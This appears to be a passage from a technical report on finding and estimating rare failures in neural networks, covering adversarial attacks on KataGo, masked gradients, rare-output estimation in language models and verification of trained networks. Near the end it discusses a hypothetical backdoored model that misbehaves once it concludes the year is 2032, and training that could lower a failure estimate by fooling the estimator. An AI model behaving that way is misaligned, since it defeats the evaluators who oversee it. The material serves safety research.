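Random testing also misses failures outside image classification. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to control a simulated humanoid or a simulated car. Catastrophic failures were so rare that random testing could miss them entirely, sometimes even when it used as much computing as training had.

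A learned search needs examples of failure to learn from, and a good agent rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained their search on failures of related but less robust agents, and reused data from the agent's own training. They then focused their tests on the situations that seemed most dangerous. This exposed failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing, in minutes to hours rather than days.

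The best-known case comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 graphics processor. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores how the game might continue. The amount of search is measured in visits per move. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best humans.

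Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not access its weights or compute gradients through it. It learned only from its own moves, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

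Training the first adversary took 20.4 processor-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

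Training a new adversary against the repaired program took 2,223 processor-days, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The new adversary exploits a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It won 97.3% against the original program at that setting. KataGo's results improved only slowly with more search. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

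The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. A Go expert on the team learned the ring strategy from game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. Years of ordinary games were evidently a poor way to find these weaknesses, much as random noise is a poor way to find an image classifier's.

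### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring attack under way. The existing adversary won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor-days, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

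In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks from this defence and two other defences. In one, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, then the adversary learned to beat the new KataGo, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that local processing might cause the weakness.

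The table shows how newly trained ring attacks fared. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article on the same research.

| Network under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more of this training | 65,536 | 27% |
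| May 2024, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different adversaries with different amounts of training, so the win rates do not rank the defences precisely. But every defended network still lost a large share of games to some version of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the vision transformer plays at a top human level with 32,768 visits. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it, so the convolutional design cannot be the only cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore such positions.

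Another adversary found a new kind of failure, leading the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no benefit in a position where the rules then prevented it from recapturing. Trained with 6% as much compute as the network, this adversary won 91% of games against it at 512 visits, but did less well when the network searched more.

The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had trained against. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's compute, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The final adversary of the contest, which won 42% at 65,536 visits, needed 26% of KataGo's compute. Within the contest, the attacking side used 18 times as much compute as the defending side. Learning to beat a known attack therefore takes little compute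 compared with finding enough different attacks to train on. The variants of the ring attack look much alike to a human player, but KataGo's defence against one variant did not reliably work against the next.

### When a gradient search misses failures

A gradient attack uses the slope of the loss at one image to predict the loss a short distance away. Some defences make the loss flat, jagged or random without moving the decision boundary. The slope then predicts nearby loss poorly, and the attack finds few failures even if many exist within the perturbation limit. Researchers call this masked or obfuscated gradients.

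One example is a defence called k-winners-take-all, in which each protected layer of the network keeps only its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, and the output then jumps. The gradient just before such a jump is a poor predictor of the output after it.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, compared three ways of searching for failures in a network with this defence and in one without it. A full search is impossible, because a grid with only two points per coordinate would have more than $10^{924}$ points for a CIFAR-10 image, so they restricted all three methods to changes of length at most 0.5 within subspaces of one to six dimensions. The grid search tested evenly spaced points, from about 1,000 in one dimension to as many as 531,441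 in six. The random search tested the same number of points, and the projected gradient attack ran with 1, 10 or 20 repeats.

The table shows the share of vulnerable images that each method found. An image counts as vulnerable if at least one of the methods found a failure.

| Network | Grid | Random | Gradient, 1 run | Gradient, 10 runs | Gradient, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
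| k-winners-take-all | 95% | 88% | 63% | 86% | 91% |
| k-winners-take-all, six dimensions only | 100% | 81% | 64% | 79% | 83% |

Ten runs of the gradient attack found every vulnerable image on the undefended network, but a single run on the defended network missed more than a third of the vulnerable images. In six dimensions, even 20 runs missed 17% of the images for which the grid search had found a failure. The grid search beat the gradient attack here only because the subspaces were so small.

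Lucas and colleagues conclude that the defence hides failures from gradient attacks without making them less common. Their figures clearly support the first claim but do not settle the second, because each percentage is a share of the vulnerable images and does not show how many images are vulnerable. The comparison is most useful as a warning sign. If a grid or random search finds failures that a gradient attack misses in the same subspace, a tester should not trust the gradient attack's score.

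Defences that add fresh random noise to every input before labelling it cause a related problem, because the gradient changes from one run to the next. Lucas and colleagues tested a defence that adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. The defence's accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise each time and 67% when the noise was always the same. Alternating between two fixed noise patterns gave 83%. Two patterns add little unpredictability, so part of the higher score may come from hampering the attack rather than from removing failures.

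Randomness also helps an attacker who can keep trying, because a randomised classifier, unlike a deterministic one, can give different answers for the same image. If it labels an image correctly with probability 0.99 each time, the chance that it does so 100 times in a row is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. An attacker who submits that image 100 times therefore has a 63% chance of at least one error, without any search.

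A search can also fail when nothing masks the gradient. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares two attacks that alter only a few pixels of an image, such as 20 for the robust CIFAR-10 models. Each attack had 10,000 iterations or queries per image. Across the CIFAR-10 tests, one attack broke 455 images that the other missed, but missed 263 that the other broke. A tester who used only one of the attacks would have reported hundreds of these images as robust.

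In the Go contest, some KataGo versions similarly looked robust because the adversaries trained to beat them, from rounds five, six and eight, did poorly. The final adversary, trained for longer, beat all of those versions even when they searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

The leaderboard scores need the same caution, because they are upper estimates of robustness. The best CIFAR-10 classifier fails on at least 24.7% of test images within the limit of 8 steps, since the attacks found those failures. Its score of 75.28% is the share of images on which four attacks found nothing, and a better attack can only lower it.

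## What sampling can still reveal about rare failures

The rule of three treats each test as a pass or a fail, but a test often provides more information than that. When a network correctly labels a noisy picture of a cat, its scores show how close it came to answering "dog". A language model that refuses a request still assigns some probability to complying. Several methods use this extra information to estimate failure rates far too low to measure by counting failures.

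### Inferring a nearby failure from loud noise

A tester can learn about small changes by trying large ones. Suppose the decision boundary is flat, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate causes errors at a rate $p$ below one half. The nearest error then lies at distance

$$\rho = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a normal variable falls below with probability $p$. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* gives an example with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 1\%$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. In 3,072 dimensions the noise itself has a typical length of 5.54. A thousand noisy copies of the image would contain about ten errors, all roughly 5.5 away from it, and their number alone implies a failure 24 times closer.

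For most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images tested, the nearest error that a projected gradient attack found was close to the predicted distance. In one ImageNet example, the model labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle" when the noise had a typical length of 31.4. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at only 0.024. An estimate based on one kind of error can therefore miss a much closer error of another kind.

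The error rate under noise can be used to estimate the clean image's distance from the nearest error only if the boundary of the failure region is nearly flat. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to failure regions of any shape, but it limits the distance from the noisy images, not from the clean one. If noise lands in a failure region with probability $p$, at least half of the noisy images lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of an error. Suppose a network fails only on inputs more than 5.71 away from the clean image. With $\sigma = 0.1$, about 1% of noisy copies fall that far out, and a typical noisy copy is less than 0.2 from an error, as the theorem requires. The clean image is still 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times the distance given by the formula.

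Some real networks break this condition. An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially resists small adversarial changes better than an ordinary one, but does no better in noise. Noise tests are still a quick way to check defences that mask gradients, because the tests don't use gradients. Several published ImageNet defences of this kind, including JPEG compression and random resizing, did not make networks more robust to Gaussian noise.

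### Splitting a rare event into common ones

When even strong random noise almost never causes an error, a tester can work toward a failure in stages. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a method called multilevel splitting to neural networks. The method needs a score that shows how close each input is to failure. For a classifier, the score $s(x)$ is the highest output for any wrong label minus the output for the right one, so the network fails when $s(x) \ge 0$.

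1. Draw a large number of inputs from the chosen distribution, such as 10,000 random changes to an image, and compute their scores.
2. Set a threshold that only the top tenth of the scores reach.
3. Discard the inputs below the threshold and duplicate the others at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each duplicate by many small random steps and reject any step that would take it below the threshold. A further acceptance rule, called Metropolis–Hastings, keeps the inputs distributed as the original distribution would be above the threshold.
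5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with higher and higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero.
6. Multiply together the fractions that passed each threshold.

With thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$ and $L_0 = -\infty$, the last step uses the identity

$$P\big(s(x)\ge 0\big)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P\big(s(x)\ge L_k \,\big|\, s(x)\ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

If there are eight levels and one input in ten passes each, the failure probability is $0.1^8 = 10^{-8}$. With 10,000 independent inputs per level, each fraction has a relative error of about 3%, and their product has a relative error of about 8.5%. Plain sampling would need about 14 billion draws for the same precision. Splitting with 1,000 small steps per input at each level needs about 70 million runs of the network, 200 times fewer.

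Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already shown that 172 of the network's 500 tested properties could be violated and that the other 328 hold. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws found no violation for eight of the 172, while splitting found violations for all of them. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. Neither method reported a violation of the other 328 properties.

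If no failure exists, the thresholds never reach zero, so the method stops and returns zero once its estimate drops below a chosen minimum. In one experiment this minimum was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. In the earlier worked example with 3,072 coordinates, noise crossed the boundary with a probability of $10^{-169}$, which is below this minimum, so splitting would return zero for an image that a single gradient step pushes across the boundary. Webb and colleagues warn that their method may be unsuitable when there is an effective adversary.

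Splitting is itself a guided search, since earlier scores determine where it looks next. Unlike an ordinary attack, it tracks how unlikely each stage was. It also needs a score that rises gradually as inputs approach failure. If a network fails only when eight pixels have exact values, the score may stay flat until all eight match, and splitting then has no advantage over plain sampling.

### Importance sampling in language models

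Another way to reach rare failures is to draw inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes them common, then correct for the change. If $p(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ under the original distribution, then

$$P_{x\sim p}(\text{failure})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x\text{ fails}\}\right].$$

Suppose a model fails on exactly one string of eight random digits, which has probability $10^{-8}$. A tester with clues about the digits, which could come from gradients as in an attack, might draw each correct digit with probability 1/2 instead of 1/10. The failure then appears once in 256 draws on average. The tester counts each appearance as $(0.1/0.5)^8 = 2.56 \times 10^{-6}$ of a failure, so the expected average over all draws is still $10^{-8}$.

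Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this approach on small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was that a particular token (a word or piece of a word) became the model's top choice after a random input. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions and picked tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 model calls, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these events even once.

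Two of the methods used importance sampling, with gradients to find input tokens that make the target more likely. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's final internal vector for each sampled input into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, so that 65,000 samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It does this without looking for a failing input. A fourth method fitted a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the decomposition, while the normal curve was barely better than always guessing the same value.

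This ranking depends on a correction that Wu and Hilton fitted using the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. They applied it partly because many estimates were exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the methods on the same benchmark without the correction. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no failing input and returned zero, while the decomposition tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method applies splitting to the model's internal vectors. Its estimates centred more closely on the truth but varied more from token to token. Some were far too low because the distribution fitted to the vectors had the wrong tails. The decomposition still scored better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily than overestimates, a weighting that may suit a safety audit.

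A single token is a very simple kind of failure, and newer methods deal with whole answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics and computational chemistry. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal representations to judge which half-written answers are more likely to end in the failure, and regularly shift the sampling effort towards them. The ideal guide for this sampling would be the exact probability that a half-written answer will end in failure, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that before the first token, this is the probability the tester wants to estimate. In practice, the guide has to be an approximation.

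### Forecasting failures from smaller tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to predict what will happen over a much larger number of queries. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is one specific output, they can calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities, even if the output never occurs.

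Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among $n$ queries. For many kinds of distribution, extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) suggests that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-\beta},$$

with constants $C$ and $\beta$ that Jones and colleagues fit to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is $10^{-8}$ among 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for 10,000 queries and $10^{-1}$ for 100,000. A test with no visible failure can thus predict that a larger deployment will contain a query that fails one time in ten.

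In the main experiments, another model wrote queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores, including the unremarkable ones.

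Ten values are a small basis for a forecast, and the result can change with the test set. The largest forecasts covered 90,000 queries for the highest risk and 500,000 for the chance of at least one harmful answer. Deployed models process billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale but have not checked.

### Between random noise and the worst case

An attack finds one failing direction, but how close does random noise have to come to that direction before it causes failures too? Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, measures this with noise that leans towards the direction of a successful attack. If $v$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the procedure draws

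$$\xi\sim\mathcal{N}(\kappa v, I)$$

and rescales $\xi$ to the size of the attack. With $\kappa = 0$ the noise favours no direction, and as $\kappa$ grows it approaches the attack itself. Rossolini takes $\kappa = d^{1/4}$, about 20 for an ImageNet photograph with $d$ coordinates, as a reference point that is still close to random noise.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet photographs, with changes of up to 8 of 255 brightness steps.

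| Attack | Success rate | Failure rate of noise at the reference $\kappa$ | $\kappa$ at which noise fails 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
| Projected gradient, 5 steps | 100% | 3.6% | 135 |
| One-step gradient sign | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| Rossolini's noisy attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |

The strongest attack finds the directions that are least useful for learning how random noise affects the model. The crude one-step attack succeeds less often, but the failures it finds extend further towards random directions. Rossolini's own attack, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, finds the failures that extend furthest.

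A low failure rate near random noise does not establish that the attack has found a narrow corner of the failure region, which is how Rossolini interprets it. Suppose the failure region is everything beyond a flat boundary at half the attack's length. At the reference $\kappa$, the noise moves only about 5% of its length towards that boundary, with very little variation, so it essentially never crosses. The failure rate would then be close to zero even though the failure region is huge. The measure does still show how relevant an attack is to random noise.

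### When a search selects the inputs

All these estimates depend on a chosen distribution, even when the method searches for failures. Like the bound from clean tests, a splitting estimate limits how well a weak search can do, but not how well a gradient search or a trained adversary can do.

The tail forecast is even more fragile because it assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. An attacker who reads each refusal and rewrites the request changes that distribution with every attempt, so the ten highest values from the test queries may not predict anything about the later ones. Jones and colleagues did not study adaptive attackers. They add that a search during testing can also find failures too rare to matter in use.

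Importance sampling requires the original probability $p(x)$ of every input it draws. Wu and Hilton could calculate it because they built their inputs from independent tokens. Nobody has an exact formula for the probability of the requests people send to a chatbot. An input that the original distribution cannot produce has a weight of zero, so it contributes nothing to the estimate even if an attacker would use it.

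Splitting relies on a score that comes from the model, so the score is available however the inputs are chosen. But it may be misleading if training has shaped it. The k-winners-take-all defence made the output jump after tiny changes, and a model could in principle show almost no sign of a failure until it receives the exact trigger.

### Estimating failures that nobody can find

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to estimate the probability of failures that no search can find. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the failure, a tester would have to write documents that convince the model of the date, and a capable model might detect small inconsistencies. With a good estimator, the tester could instead randomize the details they are unsure of, such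 as the president's name. If some rare combination would convince the model, the failure has a small but positive probability. An estimator that examines the model's internal workings might detect that passing three internal checks triggers the bad behaviour, without identifying any input that passes all three.

Wu and Hilton give an example from cryptography in which it is easy to estimate the probability of an output but infeasible to find an input that produces it. The hash function SHA-256 turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given string, so importance sampling would estimate that string's probability as zero. Treating the output as random instead gives a probability of $2^{-256}$.

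Estimation could also lead to new training methods. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains that training a model to reduce an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, because it means finding failing inputs and training on them. Training against an estimator that needs no failing inputs could reduce the probability of failures that adversarial training misses.

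So far the best evidence comes from much simpler networks. The Alignment Research Center made outperforming random sampling an explicit goal in *Competing with sampling* (2025). Wu, Lecomte and colleagues achieved this for fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Their method starts with the mean and covariance of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, along with higher-order statistics that describe departures from a normal distribution. It runs no samples through the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was more accurate than sampling with the same amount of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. This held across amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude. Its advantage grew as the event being estimated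 became rarer.

Trained networks are harder because training puts structure into the weights, which can make estimates that work for random weights badly wrong. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher there writes that they do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find such structure and use it to correct the estimate. Real inputs also make the problem harder because a developer has only examples of them, not a formula for their distribution. Hilton acknowledges that methods that search for failing inputs still perform better in the language-model experiments.

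Another obstacle is that a network's weights might hide a failure the way a scrambled program hides its workings. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that no efficient study of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If this were possible for a network's weights, examining the finished network would not help, so ARC plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. ARC also wants to train models until the estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably small. Training could then lower the estimate either by removing the failures or by finding weights for which the estimate is wrong.

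## The argument from adversarial inputs to verification, premise by premise

A verifier faces the same risk as a failure estimate when a training process or a search optimizes against it. The argument from adversarial examples suggests that the networks, programs and proofs such a search produces may defeat the verifier, even if it performs well on benchmarks. Whether they do depends mostly on the search's objective.

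### From classifier to verifier

The analogy pairs the parts of an attack with the parts of a verification problem.

| Attack on a classifier | Checking a produced artifact |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Verifier |
| Input | Verification instance (an artifact and the property to check) |
| Perturbation set | Artifacts the producer could have made instead, such as the same network with other weights |
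| Test with random noise | Benchmark suite |
| Wrong label | Slow instance or wrong verdict |
| Attack | The producer's search |
| Gradient of the classifier's loss | Whatever guides the producer's search |

The analogy is weakest in the last two rows. An attack follows the gradient of the quantity it is meant to damage. A producer (the person, training process or search that makes the artifact) usually has some other goal, such as a network that labels photographs correctly, and may never run the verifier.

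The $\sqrt{d}$ ratio does not carry over either, because there is no reason to expect a nearly flat boundary between the instances a verifier can handle and those on which it times out. In both settings, though, a failure rate measured on one distribution need not hold on another.

### Three outcomes

A produced artifact can defeat the purpose of verification in three ways, which differ in how easily the user notices.

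If the verifier is too slow, the user sees a timeout and can refuse the artifact, allow more time, or ask the producer for a version that is easier to check. This can take a lot of time and computation, but nobody ends up relying on a false guarantee.

The verifier may wrongly accept a property, and the user can't distinguish this from a correct acceptance. Benchmarks often fail to reveal the error too. The team behind α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier of 2026, notes in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues that existing benchmarks typically have no known answers for their hard instances. If no tool finds a counterexample (an allowed input that violates the property), nobody can tell whether a claimed proof is right.

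The verdict may also be correct while the property fails to capture what the user meant. The robustness property, for example, does not require the label to be correct. A network that labels every image "seven" has this property around every image and at any distance. A better verifier would not help, because the error is in the property. For digits, the user can easily fix this by also requiring the correct label. For a large program, the missing requirement may be much harder to spot.

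### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. The verifier has rare instances on which it fails.
2. Benchmarks sample different instances from those the producer makes.
3. The producer's search gains from something that is correlated with the failure.
4. The search gets a signal that it can follow towards that gain.

The conclusion is that the verifier's success rate on benchmarks does not bound its success rate on produced instances.

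The first two premises are enough to show that if failing instances exist and the producer's instances come from a different source than the benchmark's, the producer's instances could all be failing ones, whatever the benchmark score. The other two premises give a reason to expect a lower success rate on the producer's instances than on the benchmark.

Slow instances almost certainly exist. Exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance, and even α,β-CROWN settled only 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the competition's main track. The first premise is weaker for wrong verdicts, because a sound verifier can produce them only through rounding errors, bugs and similar faults.

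The second premise is easy to support, because people choose benchmarks for their own reasons. In the competition, a benchmark joins the main track if at least half of the teams entering tools vote for it. For several image benchmarks, the proposers removed the images that a fast basic method could verify. For one set of vision transformers, the proposers also removed images for which a strong gradient attack found an adversarial example, and they warn that the remaining instances may not expose unsound verifiers. A benchmark can therefore be harder than everyday instances in one respect and easier in another.

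One of the 2026 benchmarks shows how much the choice of instances matters. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed it, trained six image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per classifier. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, the verifier reached an answer on 95% of the 60,000 instances. Kaulen then picked 60 of them for the competition, including 36 that had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out. α,β-CROWN reached an answer on only 63% of these 60. The shorter time limit, six minutes on average, may explain part of the drop, but the networks and the verifier were the same.

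### Why worst-case hardness does not follow

The premises do not support the stronger conclusion that the instances a search produces are as hard as the worst case, because the search optimizes for something correlated with difficulty rather than for difficulty itself.

A toy model shows the difference. Suppose every candidate artifact has a quality, which the producer cares about, and a difficulty for the verifier. Both are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation $c$. The verifier times out when the difficulty exceeds 3, which happens for 0.13% of random candidates. The producer keeps the highest-quality candidate out of a million. Its quality averages 4.86, so its difficulty averages $4.86\,c$.

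| Correlation $c$ | Average difficulty of the chosen artifact | Chance that the verifier times out |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.97 | 0.003% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.13% |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 99.8% |

If the correlation between quality and difficulty is only 0.2, timeouts are about 14 times as common among chosen artifacts as among random candidates, so a benchmark of random candidates would greatly underestimate how often timeouts occur. But the typical chosen artifact is only about one standard deviation harder than average, while the hardest of the million candidates would be nearly five standard deviations harder. Selecting for quality resembles searching for hard instances only if the correlation is close to 1. If the correlation is negative, the chosen artifacts are easier than random ones.

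The percentages are only illustrative, because a real search does not pick from a million independent candidates, and one that follows a gradient can move much further than such a choice would. But they show why the sign and strength of the correlation, which both depend on the producer, matter so much.

### Training only for accuracy

Training only for accuracy does not use the verifier. For many inputs to the resulting network, a quick attack finds an adversarial example, which proves that the robustness property is false. Verification becomes slow when the network is robust enough for attacks to fail.

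Adversarial training, which also makes no use of the verifier, is the closest well-measured case. De Palma (2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*) trained such a network on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 2 of 255 brightness steps. It labelled 73.3% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, but a verifier with up to 600 seconds per image proved robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the figures were 34.2% and 17.4%, so the gap varies a good deal between tasks.

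Verification is slow because the verifier may have to consider many combinations of cases. Most of these networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If a unit's input keeps the same sign under every allowed change to the image, the unit is stable, and the verifier can replace it with a linear rule. If the sign can change, the unit is unstable, and the verifier may have to consider both cases. With $u$ unstable units, there are up to $2^u$ combinations.

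Training for accuracy does not penalize unstable units, and it probably benefits from some of them, since they let the network respond differently to similar images. The third premise therefore seems to hold here for slow instances, with the ordinary training gradient supplying the signal. This kind of training does not reward wrong verdicts, so any that occur are accidental.

### Training to be easy to verify

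A producer can also put a price on unstable units. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a term to the training loss for every unit:

$$-\tanh(1 + \hat{u}\,\hat{l})$$

Here $\hat{l}$ and $\hat{u}$ are lower and upper bounds on the unit's input over all allowed changes to the image. If the bounds have the same sign, the unit is stable, their product is positive and the term is close to −1. If zero lies well between them, the product is negative and the term rises towards +1. The function is smooth, so training can follow its gradient, which it could not do with a count of unstable units.

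Xiao and colleagues also used simpler measures. They penalised large weights, set very small weights to zero and removed units that were almost always on or almost always off. The table shows how these measures affected an MNIST network when each pixel could change by at most 0.1. Each row adds one measure to those above it.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Images proved robust | Average solving time |
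|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on large weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| + very small weights set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| + rarely switching units removed | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| + stability term | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 s |

The first row is not quite comparable with the others because verification was so slow that Xiao and colleagues tested only 100 images, with a limit of one hour each. The other rows cover all 10,000 images with a limit of two minutes each. Even so, the solving time fell from about 50 minutes to half a second, while accuracy fell by half a percentage point. The stability term alone accounts for a factor of 13 in the speedup.

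The stability term reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-10. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, it raised the share of images proved robust from 7.1% to 20.3%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5% and accuracy under a gradient attack fell from 31.3% to 26.8%. The network trained with the term may well have been less robust than the one trained without it, even though it could be proved robust on more images.

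Later methods, known as certified training, build a simple verifier into the training loop. The usual choice is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit, layer by layer. These bounds are quick to compute but loose. Suppose the input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, one unit computes $2+x$, another computes $2-x$, and the output is their sum. The output is always 4. The intervals for the two units are 2 to 3 and 1 to 2, so the method concludes only that the output lies between 3 and 5, and it cannot prove that the output stays below 4.5.

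Surprisingly, training works better with these loose bounds than with tighter ones. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites the explanation that tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to optimize. This bears directly on the fourth premise, because a rough signal with a usable slope can help a search more than an accurate signal without one.

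Most recent methods combine an attack with the interval bounds. A typical loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{bound}},$$

where $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss on an attacked image and $L_{\text{bound}}$ is computed from the worst output that the bounds allow. Melis and colleagues vary this recipe by training the network to match the outputs of an adversarially trained teacher, which has the same architecture. They then use α,β-CROWN to check the finished network. The table compares teachers and students.

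| Images and limit | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.4% | 93.8% | 0 of 10 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Student | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | 0 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | 0 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
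| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.8% | 33.2% | 0 of 10 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

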